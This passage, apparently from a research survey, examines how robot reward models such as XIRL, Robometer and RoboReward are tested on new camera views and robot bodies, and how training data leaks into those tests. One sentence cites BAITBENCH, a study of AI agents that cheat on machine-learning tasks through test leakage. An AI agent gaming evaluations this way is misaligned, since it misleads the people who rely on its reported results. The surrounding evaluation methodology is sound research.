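### When a second camera hurts

Averaging scores from several cameras can give worse results than using the best camera alone. When Tu and colleagues tested the original Robometer on picking up a cube, the best camera's scores had a correlation of 0.788 with true progress. Averaging them with the worst camera's scores reduced the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras in the trial gave 0.501. Giving more weight to cameras with a clearer view didn't reliably improve the results either. On the peg task, it gave a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights.

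A model that processes both views together can be more accurate than one whose scores are averaged across views. On all four tasks, AnyviewMeter's error with two cameras was 41% to 69% lower than the error from averaging the fine-tuned model's scores. Most of the improvement came from how AnyviewMeter combined the views, and less came from the added geometry. *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026) also found that learned fusion reduced error on a cabinet task, to 4.11% with three cameras from 5.90% with the best single camera.

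These results support adding a camera more than replacing one. AnyviewMeter always used the same standard second camera, so the model had a stable view even when the other camera was far outside the training range.

Reporting only the result from the best camera position can hide the same problem. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward on varied camera positions, then reported, for each task, how often the reward ranked pairs of states correctly with the best camera arrangement and instruction. This shows how well the reward can work under favourable conditions, but someone who has to put the camera wherever it fits also needs the worst result and the spread.

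AnyviewMeter's results have other limitations. Tu and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep using validation error on the held-out groups of camera directions, so those groups had some influence on the results. Only the narrower field of view played no part in this choice, but it was an easy test for the fine-tuned model on three of the four tasks, with errors about as low as those within the training range, or lower. Each comparison used a single training run, so we don't know how much the results vary by chance.

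The tests also covered only new cameras, not a new body. On a real arm, the researchers tested the model with the same fixed and wrist cameras used in training. They included reversed and frozen clips, which check whether a model is merely counting time, but didn't move the cameras. They didn't train a policy on any of the rewards, so it remains unknown whether the lower error would lead to better behaviour.

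### How earlier studies changed the view

Researchers studied changes of viewpoint well before large reward models appeared. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) divides the methods into those that translate a demonstration into the learner's view and those that learn features shared across views.

Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, took the second approach. They trained a classifier to distinguish expert behaviour from other behaviour and used its output as the reward. They trained a second classifier on the same features to identify which environment an image came from, and adjusted those features to make it fail. In principle, this prevents the reward from depending on the camera.

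Their tests changed several things at once. A task with a moving point changed the target's colour and moved the camera angle by about 40°. A task with a two-jointed arm changed the camera angle, the target's colour and the arm's length, and moving the camera also turned about 30% of the largely grey background black. Of the four combinations, the arm task tested a new body with a new camera but neither change separately. The camera wasn't held out either, because the classifiers kept training on images from the learner's view. In further tests that varied the camera angle, the point's final performance changed fairly steadily with the angle, while the arm's was more erratic. For a balancing pendulum, the researchers changed only the colour, because moving the camera left the shared features with too little information.

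Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, used synchronised videos, which two people with smartphones can record. Training brings together the embeddings of one moment seen from two views and pushes apart different moments from the same view. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, write the loss as

max(‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α, 0)

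Here a is a frame, p shows the same moment from another camera, n shows a distant moment from the same camera, and α is a margin. The first term is the squared length of the camera shift δ for that moment, so training directly reduces the shift between the two cameras. A test is needed to determine whether it also reduces the shift to a third camera.

Zakka and colleagues compared XIRL with a single-view version of this method. That was reasonable for X-MAGICAL, but the single-view version lacks the paired views that teach the encoder to ignore the camera's position. XIRL's better results therefore don't show which method works better when the camera moves.

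Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, came closer to isolating the viewpoint. Their reward, DVD, estimates whether two videos show the same task. It learned from a few robot demonstrations and a large collection of videos of people, and a robot then used it to choose actions that matched a human video. The researchers tested it in three new simulated environments:

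1. The first changed the colours.
2. The second changed the colours and the viewpoint.
3. The third changed the colours, the viewpoint and the arrangement of the objects.

No environment changed only the viewpoint. Comparing the first two environments gives some idea of the viewpoint's effect when the colours are also new. However, the robot chose its actions with a separate model that predicted future images, and Chen and colleagues retrained this model in each environment. A lower success rate in the second environment could therefore come from worse predictions, a worse reward or both. Adding human videos raised success by about 20 percentage points on average over training with robot videos alone. This is good evidence that varied videos help with new environments in general, but it doesn't show how much they help with a new camera position.

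### Cropped images in training

Many image models train on randomly cropped, shifted or rotated copies of their images. This practice, called augmentation, can make the models more robust, but it also makes some camera tests easier. Turning a camera slightly to one side moves the picture across the frame, much as a shifted crop does. Rolling the camera rotates the picture, and zooming in resembles cropping and enlarging it. Chen and colleagues, for example, rotated DVD's training videos by up to 15° either way and then cropped them at random.

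Li and colleagues trained their policies on images 64 pixels wide and shifted them at random by up to 4 pixels. If the camera had a 60° field of view, a 4-pixel shift near the centre would correspond roughly to turning the camera by 4°, the smallest turn in their camera tests. The shifts applied to the policies' images, but a reward trained with the same shifts would already have been trained on images very close to those in that test.

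Moving the camera sideways shifts near objects further across the image than distant ones, and it may hide a block behind the gripper. Cropping a picture can't reproduce either effect. A tester should list the augmentations used to train the reward, work out which camera movements they imitate, and include at least one test camera that changes what is hidden. Comparing the new camera's scores with those from shifted copies of the old images would also show how much of the drop in performance comes from the shift alone.

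### Why results for policies don't settle the question

Researchers now have good evidence on how to make policies robust to new viewpoints. Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies in Visual Imitation*, trained policies to imitate demonstrations filmed from random positions. Their best design opened a cabinet 69% as far as the expert did when the cameras were fixed, and 64% as far when they were placed randomly. An alternative that received the camera's geometry as an extra input fell from 64% to 40%. In most of these experiments, the test cameras came from the same range of positions as the training cameras.

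In *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training on five views instead of one raised success on one task from 42% to 55% with 50 demonstrations. But the policy in that test used the front camera, which was also in the training set. The extra views usefully improved performance from a familiar view, but the test didn't measure transfer to a new one.

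Even a policy result from entirely new cameras wouldn't apply directly to rewards, because a policy needs the robot's position and a reward for sweeping may not. Nakura and colleagues found that compressing each image into a single summary made policies perform much worse when the cameras varied. XIRL's encoder also reduces each image to a short vector, which is a reason to test it with varied cameras, though the lost details may not matter for scoring the task.

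The policies in Nakura and colleagues' study also received the gripper's position and, on the cabinet task, images from a wrist camera, so when the outside view changed, they had information that a reward based only on that view lacks. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can also exploit unfinished states that look finished from a new camera position, whereas a policy that imitates demonstrations can't.

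If the policy and the reward in a retraining test both use images from the new camera, either could cause poor results. Training a second policy on the same images with the ground-truth reward would show whether the policy can learn from that view. This ambiguity wouldn't arise in X-MAGICAL, where only the reward uses images.

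## Overlap between the training data and the held-out test

Test videos of a robot held out of training can still overlap with the training videos in other ways. The robot may start from the same positions, move in the same direction, work in the same laboratory or closely resemble a robot in the training set. Any of these can raise a reward's test score even if the reward works poorly on unfamiliar bodies.

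*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that cheat on machine-learning tasks, describes three ways test information gets into training. Samples from one source may end up on both sides of the split, test samples may nearly duplicate training samples, or developers may consult the same test set repeatedly. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a reproduction of a model that predicts robot motion, found an extreme case of the first problem. The released code cut recordings into overlapping 40-row windows and split the windows at random, so a test window could share 39 of its 40 rows with a training window. The reproduction held out whole episodes instead.

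Holding out a body avoids that particular mistake, because all of the body's videos leave the training set together. The overlaps below can remain.

### How X-MAGICAL's demonstrations were made

The 1,000 demonstrations for each body come from policies that Zakka and colleagues trained on the ground-truth reward with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They discarded failed attempts. They later trained the held-out body in the same environment with the same algorithm, and set its starting position with the same random rule.

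The blocks' starting arrangements in the training and test data overlap heavily. Four numbers describe each arrangement: the height of the blocks' row and the horizontal position of each block. Three training bodies supply up to 3,000 videos, which cover these four numbers about as densely as a grid with seven values for each (7⁴ = 2,401). For any arrangement the gripper starts with, the training videos probably include a stick sweeping blocks from a similar one.

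This overlap is harmless, and even helps to isolate the effect of the body, if the claim is about a new body in the same workspace. It matters if the claim is that the reward will work for a new robot in a new place. A success rate that falls as the starting arrangement gets further from its nearest neighbour in the training videos would be a sign that the overlap is affecting the result. As a control, a tester could leave a band of row heights out of all the training videos, then test both a familiar body and the new one in that band. If the success rate drops about as much for both, the starting positions are probably responsible, but if it drops much more for the new body, the body is also contributing.

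The outcomes also overlap, though less obviously. Every demonstrating policy was maximising the fraction of blocks inside the zone, which is also the measure used later to score the new policy. A block just over the line counts as fully as one in the middle, so these policies gained no reward for pushing it further. XIRL's goal embedding averages their final frames and therefore matches the test's scoring rule unusually well. Videos of people sweeping up for their own purposes would end in states that match the rule less closely, and nobody would have filtered those videos with the ground-truth reward.

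Human demonstrations would be a good control, and they are feasible, since Zakka and colleagues steered all four bodies by hand to illustrate the task. A tester could also leave a known share of failures in the training videos, or train the new policy with a different algorithm, which might explore states that soft actor-critic rarely visits. If the reward works only with perfect demonstrations and the original algorithm, the claim should include both conditions.

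### Is the reward following the blocks or the robot?

Every robot in X-MAGICAL starts below the blocks, and the goal zone is always at the top, so progress tends to coincide with upward movement for every body. An encoder that had learned to detect whether the robot is near the top, instead of whether the blocks are in the zone, could seem to transfer to a new body because that body also has to move up.

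This is an inference from the benchmark's layout. No one has demonstrated the fault in XIRL, and there are reasons to doubt that height explains everything. The short stick and the gripper often make several trips, so they pass the same height at different stages of the task. An encoder that recorded only height could not tell those stages apart, and the training objective would penalise it for returning to the wrong frame. Zakka and colleagues also cropped each training video at random, which changes the robot's apparent height from one video to the next, though not the direction of its movement. An encoder would be most likely to rely on height if the training bodies were the medium and long sticks, which need fewer trips.

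A reward for the robot's height alone would be a simple control:

r_h(s) = −(y_top − y_robot)² / κ

Here y_robot is the robot's vertical position, y_top is the top of the workspace, and κ is the average squared gap between them at the start, so the reward begins near −1 and rises to 0. It does not depend on the blocks. A tester would train policies for all four bodies on r_h and score them with the ground-truth reward, as for XIRL.

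With the height reward, the long stick might do quite well, since driving upwards could carry all three blocks with it. The short stick would probably leave some behind. The height reward doesn't use any information about the blocks, so for each body, only XIRL's advantage over it is evidence that a reward for sweeping has transferred.

If the two rewards did equally well, we still wouldn't know what XIRL's encoder had learned. Placing the robot and the blocks independently in the simulator can help us find out. The scores below are invented.

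| | Blocks below the zone | Blocks in the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot near the bottom | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Robot near the top | −0.3 | 0 |

Moving the robot up adds 0.7 to the reward, while moving the blocks into the zone adds only 0.3. A robot that parks at the top without any blocks would therefore score higher than one that delivers all three and backs away. Ordinary demonstrations could easily hide this problem, because most end with both the robot and the blocks near the top.

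### Near-duplicate bodies in training

In X-MAGICAL, a tester can measure how much the medium stick's result depends on the similar short and long sticks by training without the short stick, then without the long stick, then without both. If the result drops sharply when one stick is removed, it depended on that stick.

A real robot that is absent from the training data may still resemble robots that are in it. The Robometer paper counts the Trossen, a two-armed system, among the robots absent from its training data. But the data include Mobile ALOHA, which also has two arms, and many recordings of the WidowX, an arm also sold by Trossen Robotics. The Trossen recordings therefore test a different robot, but one similar to some of those in training.

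Removing a similar robot's dataset also leaves less data to train on, which may itself lower the score. The tester therefore needs a second comparison that removes an equally large dataset from a less similar robot. Suppose a reward scores 0.92 after full training, 0.80 without the most similar robot's data and 0.90 without an unrelated robot's data. Having less data then explains about 0.02 of the 0.12 drop, and losing the similar body explains the other 0.10.

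### The same scene with a person and a robot

Some collections show a person and a robot doing the same task in matching scenes. An encoder can learn from these pairs what stays the same when the body changes. Robometer's training set has four paired collections, which contribute 35,902 of its 1,059,370 trajectories. Liang and colleagues included this kind of data to encourage representations that don't depend on the body.

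If a tester removes the robot half of the human-robot video pairs and calls the robot held out, the human half may still show the test's objects, table, camera position and finished arrangement. A reward could recognise that arrangement when the robot produces it, yet fail in a scene that no person had demonstrated. X-REAL has a similar limitation, even though its videos aren't formally paired. All nine bodies move five pens between the same kinds of cup, so holding out the tongs would still leave the same task and objects in the training data.

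The movements may match as well. Zakka and colleagues contrast X-REAL with the human pushing videos from their other experiment by noting that the people in X-REAL weren't trying to mimic a robot. This suggests that the people in the pushing videos moved like one. If so, the transfer from a person to a simulated arm was easier than it would be from ordinary video.

This overlap shows up as a higher score on robot scenes that also appear in human training videos than on scenes that don't. To control for it, a tester can remove both the human and robot videos in each test pair from the training data and replace them with the same number of human videos from other scenes. The new score shows how well the reward works when human videos provide general knowledge of the task without showing the test scenes.

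### RoboReward's benchmark has new tasks but familiar robots

*RoboReward* (January 2026) builds its benchmark from two sources, Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. Open X-Embodiment is a pool of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories, and *RoboReward* uses at most 1,200 episodes from each dataset in the pool. RoboArena contains attempts by robot policies, including many failures, with progress scores from human evaluators.

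The Open X episodes are all successes, so the developers turned some of them into failures in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot on the stove".
- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ended with the task unfinished.

Each example has a grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The developers divided the original task descriptions between training, validation and test before making the changes that can turn one video into several examples. This order is sensible, because dividing the examples afterwards could have put the same video in both training and test. People then checked every test label, which left 2,831 test examples. The training set has 45,072.

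Task descriptions that are new in the test may differ from those in the training data more in wording than in content. For example, "put the cup in the sink" and "place the mug in the sink" would count as two descriptions. The test's robots and laboratories also appear in the training data, because all 23 test datasets supply training examples. A model can still score poorly on a dataset it was trained on. RoboReward-8B, the larger of the two models, had an average error of 0.67 grades overall but 1.39 on a pair of xArm robots with 161 training examples.

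One of the models under test also helped produce the labels. GPT-5 mini analysed the Open X videos, planned the changed instructions and checked the resulting grades. It then came second of 22 models on the benchmark, ahead of the larger GPT-5. On the Open X part, its error was 0.68, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On RoboArena, where people had graded the attempts, its error was 0.86, slightly worse than Qwen3-VL-8B's 0.85.

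We would expect that reversal if GPT-5 mini benefited from helping to write the questions. RoboArena differs in other ways too, so the evidence isn't conclusive. The human check removed wrong labels, but it couldn't restore the examples that GPT-5 mini had rejected earlier. A fairer comparison would use labels from people or from a model that isn't being tested.

### Robometer's new recordings

The new recordings used to test Robometer, from March 2026, rule out more of this overlap. The set, called RBM-EVAL-OOD ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data), comes from the University of Southern California, MIT and the University of Texas at Dallas. Three of its six robot bodies are absent from Robometer's training set.

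Liang and colleagues say the new set has 976 trajectories, but their counts by laboratory add up to 571. The survey of reward models by a different group, Liang and colleagues in Singapore, also lists 571. Of the 571 trajectories, 207 show a robot absent from the training data, so nearly two thirds show a robot that was in it.

The table compares this set with unseen recordings from datasets that Robometer trained on. It reports value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between a model's score and time within successful videos.

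| Model | Familiar datasets | New recordings |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| VLAC | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TOPReward | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| RoboDopamine-8B | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Robometer | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Eight of the nine scores are higher on the new recordings, including Robometer's, which rises slightly. Even GVL, which only prompts GPT-5 mini with shuffled frames, scores higher, which supports the suspicion that the new videos are easier for reasons unrelated to the robots. New recordings can't be copies of the training videos, but they aren't necessarily a harder test.

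One familiar dataset, BC-Z, accounts for much of the gap between Robometer's scores on familiar datasets and on new recordings. BC-Z's recordings continue for very different lengths of time after the task is done. The robot makes no further progress during that idle time, which lowers the VOC of even a perfect reward. Robometer scored 0.785 on BC-Z, its lowest score on the nine familiar datasets. Without BC-Z, its average on the familiar datasets rises from 0.919 to 0.936, close to its 0.945 on the new recordings.

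A better way to look for the effect of a new body is to compare familiar and absent robots within the new recordings.

| Recordings | Robot in Robometer's training set | Robometer | RoboReward-8B | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC Franka | Yes | 0.949 | 0.909 | 0.480 |
| USC xArm | Yes | 0.980 | 0.914 | 0.160 |
| MIT Franka | Yes | 0.945 | 0.899 | 0.471 |
| USC Koch | No | 0.967 | 0.916 | 0.384 |
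| USC Trossen | No | 0.910 | 0.726 | 0.390 |
| UTD SO-101 | No | 0.916 | 0.930 | 0.497 |

Robometer averages 0.958 on robots in its training data and 0.931 on robots missing from it. TOPReward, which prompts a general model without any reward training, rises from 0.370 on the first group to 0.424 on the second, so the second group's videos don't look harder. This suggests that the change of body slightly lowers Robometer's score, a drop that the overall averages didn't show.

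The evidence is limited, though, with three sets of recordings on each side and different tasks in each. RoboReward-8B's training data also lack the three absent robots, and its average falls by 0.05, but only because of the Trossen. The Trossen's tasks include unzipping a pencil case and stirring a pot, which may be hard to judge whichever robot does them. Determining whether the unfamiliar robot or the tasks caused the drop would require recordings of a familiar robot doing the same tasks in the same place.

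The laboratories aren't entirely new either. Four of the six sets come from USC, and both RoboReward and Robometer trained on recordings of a Jaco arm from USC. That arm worked in a toy kitchen, so the scenes may have little in common, but data collected after training can still come from a familiar laboratory. Robometer's training includes some protection against learning a laboratory's appearance. When it compares videos of different tasks, both come from the same dataset half the time, so the background alone isn't enough to identify which one matches the instruction.

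Robometer's full training set draws on many of the Open X datasets behind RoboReward's test, so it may include some of the test videos with different labels. For the comparison on RoboReward's benchmark, Liang and colleagues avoided this overlap by using a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's training data. The comparison is therefore fair, and this version had an error of 0.75, against 0.85 for RoboReward-4B.

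### What the base model saw

Robometer and RoboReward both start from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model whose full training data are unknown. Those data can't include the new recordings if the recordings were made after Qwen3-VL was trained. They could include other videos of the same robots, since small arms such as the Koch and the SO-101 are popular with hobbyists who post videos online. Robometer's developers can therefore claim only that these bodies were absent from the reward's training set.

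XIRL's encoder is easier to check. It starts from a network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Zakka and colleagues also tried rewards based on SimCLR, another way of training an image network. A version trained only on ImageNet did much better with the long stick than one trained only on X-MAGICAL, although both did poorly with the medium stick. A reward can evidently have some success with the long stick without training on robot videos, so a good result with that stick is weaker evidence of transfer.

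The equivalent control for a large reward model is its base model, prompted to judge the same videos. TOPReward does roughly this with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which is twice the size of Robometer's base. TOPReward has a VOC of 0.40 on the new recordings and Robometer has 0.94, which indicates that most of Robometer's ability to track time came from its later training. However, TOPReward extracts its score differently, so part of the gap may come from the scoring method.

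Another option is to test on data newer than the base model. *RoboTrustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate robot videos, draws on the DROID dataset, which one model's training data might have included. It therefore retested that model on 30 cases from a dataset released after the model. Human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 differed from the original ratings by at most 0.032 on any of five measures, which makes it less likely that memorised DROID videos explained the results. But the newer cases came from AgiBot, whose robots already appeared in earlier public datasets, so a model could have seen the same robots in training even if it had not seen these recordings.

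The surest way to avoid overlap when testing transfer to new bodies is to build a body after the base model's release, for instance by fitting an existing arm with newly designed fingers. The arm would not be new, so the result would support a claim only about the fingers.

### An audit before the test

Most of these overlaps can be found with the same procedure:

1. List where everything came from.
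2. Search the training data for the nearest match to each test video.
3. Remove the closest body or dataset and train the reward again.
4. Repeat the test and compare the scores.

The list should cover the base model, the reward's training videos, any images used for the goal embedding, and the data used to choose settings. For each, the tester records the robot, gripper, laboratory, camera, objects, task wording, collection date and source of the labels. Each entry should be marked present, absent or unknown. Here are some entries for two of the tests in this section.

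| | XIRL with the gripper held out | Robometer on the SO-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's data | Public photographs | Unknown |
| Test body in the reward's training data | Absent | Absent |
| Test environment or laboratory | Present | Absent from the listed sources |
| Source of success labels | Ground-truth reward | Mostly assumed from successful demonstrations, with some human and model labels |

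The list should also record how often developers have already used the test body. X-MAGICAL has had the same four bodies since 2021, and developers who use a method's gripper score to guide changes gradually fit the method to the gripper, even if the training set contains no gripper video.

For the search, the tester converts frames into vectors with a general image network, h. Each test frame x gets a distance to its nearest training frame:

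d(x) = min_j ‖h(x) − h(x_j)‖

The median of d summarizes each video. To judge whether that median is small, the tester can calculate the same number for each training dataset against all the others. If the test videos are closer to the training data than the training datasets are to one another, the test is less new than "held-out" suggests. The closest pairs are worth inspecting by eye.

The reward's own encoder is a poor choice for h because it is trained to give different bodies similar embeddings at the same stage of the task. A close match could therefore reflect successful transfer rather than overlap in the data. Task descriptions also need a search by meaning, since exact matching misses paraphrases. Neither search will detect that every robot moves upwards, so the height reward is a separate control.

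If retraining is too expensive, the tester can instead remove the test items most similar to the training data. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small language models for robots and other devices, describes doing this for its own benchmarks. Its developers searched for overlapping text and similar meanings, removed the matches and compared the scores, which changed by no more than 2.5 points on most benchmarks. However, the remaining items may be easier or harder than the ones removed, and the model has still learned from the overlapping training data.

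Retraining on X-MAGICAL is quick. Zakka and colleagues needed up to 30 minutes to train an encoder and just under four hours to train a gripper policy, with as many as five seeds running in parallel on one desktop computer. Removing a body and retesting the gripper would therefore take about four and a half hours. Training Robometer took around two days on four high-end processors, so only a well-equipped laboratory could repeat it for every suspicious dataset. For Robometer, it makes sense to start with the dataset that the search ranks closest.

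## Shared backgrounds, objects and colours

When the gripper replaces a stick in X-MAGICAL, most of the picture stays the same, because the same program draws the same background, blocks and pink goal zone from the same overhead view. XIRL's encoder takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total. If each body covered 3% of the picture (an invented figure), swapping one for the other would change at most 6% of the pixels, or about 3,000.

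A small change in the pixels can change an embedding a lot, so a good score on the gripper isn't guaranteed. But nearly everything the encoder could have relied on in training is still available to it, including details unrelated to sweeping.

### Two explanations for one good score

If a reward trained on sticks works well on the gripper, the encoder may be detecting whether the blocks are in the zone. That would be legitimate, even though the blocks look exactly as they did in training, because the blocks and the zone define the task.

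The encoder may instead detect something that merely accompanies success, such as how much of the pink goal zone is visible. The zone starts empty, and each block that enters it hides some of the pink. The covered area therefore grows with progress for all four bodies, so a reward based on it would seem to transfer to the gripper. But that reward would also rise if the robot parked on the empty zone. As with the robot's height, nobody has shown that XIRL's encoder relies on this cue.

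Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) separates a causal feature u, such as an object's shape and position, from a shortcut feature v, such as a background texture that always accompanies the object in training. A policy free of shortcuts chooses its actions from u alone. The equivalent condition for a reward is

r(u, v) = r(u) for every v

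Ordinary demonstrations can't show whether a reward meets this condition, because u and v change together in them. Replacing the robot doesn't separate u and v either, since the gripper's blocks cover the pink just as the sticks' blocks did.

XIRL's training offers some protection because Zakka and colleagues randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue in about 80% of the video samples and turned about 20% of them grey. The encoder had to match frames from videos with different colours, so the exact shade of pink was an unreliable cue. But if the zone still stood out from the background in grey, the encoder could have measured how much of the zone remained visible.

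### GraphIRL and the blocks' appearance

Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, compared XIRL with GraphIRL, a method whose reward does not use colour or texture. GraphIRL replaces each image with the four coordinates of a box around each object and the distances between the objects' centres. A network processes each object alone and in pairs with the others, then averages the results into one vector. The remaining steps are the same as in XIRL, with cycle-consistency training and a reward based on the squared distance to a goal vector.

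The researchers used two versions of the sweeping task, the original (Standard) and a more varied one (Diverse). Diverse gives each block one of four colours, one of six shapes, a size between 0.75 and 1.25 times the original and a random starting angle. They learned each reward from three bodies and trained a policy for the fourth, either in the same version or in the other.

When the version stayed the same, whether Standard or Diverse, GraphIRL and XIRL performed about equally well on new bodies, so varied blocks alone didn't give GraphIRL an advantage. Their results differed more when both the body and the version changed. With rewards learned in Standard and policies trained in Diverse, the gripper succeeded in 58% of attempts with GraphIRL and 35% with XIRL, averaged over five seeds. The long stick succeeded in 99% with GraphIRL and 56% with XIRL, also averaged over five seeds. In the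 opposite direction, GraphIRL did better for three of the four bodies.

If Kumar and colleagues had changed only the robot's body, the two rewards would have looked interchangeable, because that test couldn't distinguish a reward that ignores the blocks' appearance from one that depends on it.

The result doesn't show that XIRL relied on an incidental cue. The encoder might have learned to track the blocks but recognised them only in their original colour and shape, in which case it would still fail in Diverse. The experiment also didn't test a familiar body with unfamiliar blocks, so we don't know how much of the gap would appear without a change of body.

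GraphIRL also had an advantage during policy training. It computed its boxes from the simulator's record of object positions, so unlike XIRL, it never had to find an unfamiliar block in an image. On a real robot, GraphIRL's reward would need an object detector, whose mistakes would affect the score. The listed changes in Diverse all concern the blocks, not the background or the goal zone, so how much pink was covered could have remained a useful cue in both versions.

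Kumar and colleagues also learned rewards from videos of people and used them to train a simulated xArm, a robot arm. In a reaching task, the arm succeeded every time with GraphIRL and 48% of the time with XIRL. In a pushing task, the rates were 83% and 19%. XIRL gave low rewards even to successful attempts, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the difference in appearance. That is plausible, but the body also changed, and these tests don't separate the two effects.

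They then repeated the pushing task from the XIRL paper, but varied the goal position and removed the simulator's sparse reward, which had supplemented the learned reward in the original experiment. XIRL's success rate was 12.5%, compared with 45.5% for GraphIRL and 61% for a hand-written reward. The original result may therefore have depended a good deal on the sparse reward or the fixed goal.

### How much can a generic encoder do?

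An encoder trained only on everyday photographs is a useful control for tests on a new robot body or camera position, because it has learned nothing about sweeping.

Zakka and colleagues included two such controls. One was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet. They removed its final layer and used the 512 numbers it then output to measure distances. XIRL starts from the same network and ImageNet weights, then adds a 32-number output and trains on the demonstrations, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what the demonstrations contributed. When the test body also appeared in the demonstrations, policies learned faster with XIRL than with the ImageNet control.

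The other control used SimCLR, which trains a network to recognise two distorted copies of a picture as the same picture. SimCLR features learned from ImageNet had some success with the long stick but did poorly with the medium stick, where XIRL did much better.

The long stick is also much easier to train. Zakka and colleagues trained its policies for 75,000 steps, compared with 225,000 for the medium stick and 500,000 each for the short stick and the gripper. As with the height reward, a crude signal may be enough for the long stick to sweep some blocks into the zone, which may also be why XIRL still reached 56% with it on unfamiliar blocks.

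A benchmark's power is its ability to give different scores to a reward that transfers and one that doesn't. Suppose policies trained on a generic encoder's reward succeed 70% of the time with the long stick and 15% with the medium stick, and the best possible policy reaches 95% with either. Learning from other bodies can then add at most 25 points with the long stick and 80 with the medium one. If results vary by 10 points between seeds, a modest share of the possible gain could be hard to distinguish from noise with the long stick but would be easy to see with the medium one.

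These figures are invented, because the SimCLR results are learning curves without a table of scores. The curves cover only those two sticks, so they don't show how well generic SimCLR features would work with the gripper, the most demanding body to hold out. A new test should run the generic control on every held-out body and report the learned reward's advantage over it separately for each.

### When the background reveals the task

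X-MAGICAL has only one task, so its background can't indicate which task the robot should be doing. But large reward models learn many tasks from recordings made in many laboratories. If one laboratory always films drawers and another always films cups, a model may be able to identify the task from the wall behind the robot as reliably as from the objects.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, which also supplied much of RoboReward's data. They used general image encoders to compare the first image of each recording. Images within a dataset varied far less than those in ordinary vision datasets, and the robot datasets formed separate clusters with little overlap.

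A short calculation shows how this creates shortcuts. Let u be the task and v the viewpoint. Their mutual information, I(u, v), is the number of bits that one reveals about the other, and H is entropy, the amount of variety in each. Xing and colleagues measured the strength of the association by

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Take two datasets of equal size with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and assume that task and viewpoint are independent within each. The viewpoint reveals which dataset a recording came from and nothing more about the task, so I(u, v) is one bit. Each total entropy is one bit for the choice of dataset plus the average entropy within the datasets. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets (two for tasks and two for viewpoints), then

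Ī(u, v) = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the association is a perfect 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints per dataset, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the association falls to 1/3.

More variety therefore weakens the association by this measure, but I(u, v) remains one bit, so the background still identifies the dataset with certainty. Removing that clue requires the datasets to share tasks or viewpoints.

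Xing and colleagues tested on a real arm whether a policy follows the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction. They fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained policy, on one task filmed from camera A and another filmed from camera B, then tested it with the cameras swapped. When asked for the second task from camera A, the policy could carry out the first instead. People scored how strongly it followed the viewpoint, with 0 meaning not at all.

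| Training data | Reliance on the viewpoint | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original two datasets | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus synthetic images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The data with the third object had its own instruction and didn't show either original task from the other camera. It still gave the two datasets something in common, and the reliance on viewpoint disappeared.

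Adding cameras without this overlap can reduce performance. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint. The success rate of the policy they tested dropped to zero when the pairings of task and viewpoint were swapped.

The study tested policies, and it did not identify which shortcuts a policy picks up from the whole of Open X-Embodiment, a limitation stated in the paper. A reward model could learn the same association, though, and the experiment is easy to adapt. A tester would film both tasks from both cameras and score every video under both instructions. A reward that relies on the viewpoint would score each video higher under the instruction usually paired with its camera, whatever the robot did.

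If a laboratory films a held-out arm at the same bench as one used in training, the reward may identify the task from the bench. Its score may then overstate how well it would evaluate the held-out arm elsewhere.

### Changing one part of the picture

A good reward should respond to some changes but not others. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) sets out both requirements for policies, whose actions should stay about the same when the background changes or irrelevant objects disappear, but change when the target object moves.

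Li and colleagues tested both requirements on their reward, DiTaR. In simulation, heavy changes in lighting altered DiTaR's reward by 19%, compared with 30% to 50% for the three other rewards. Shuffling nearby frames, which disrupts the order of the task, lowered DiTaR's reward by 22%, only slightly more than the change from lighting. ReWiND did worse on both tests. Lighting changed its reward by 30%, and shuffling barely changed it.

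For X-MAGICAL, five interventions would help to separate the explanations for a good score:

1. Recolour the goal zone.
2. Change the background.
3. Erase the robot.
4. Put the robot in the zone and leave the blocks outside.
5. Show the finished arrangement of blocks with no robot.

The first three are worth applying to images of both the finished and the unfinished task. A harmless change may shift both rewards equally, and the gap between them shows whether the reward still distinguishes the two.

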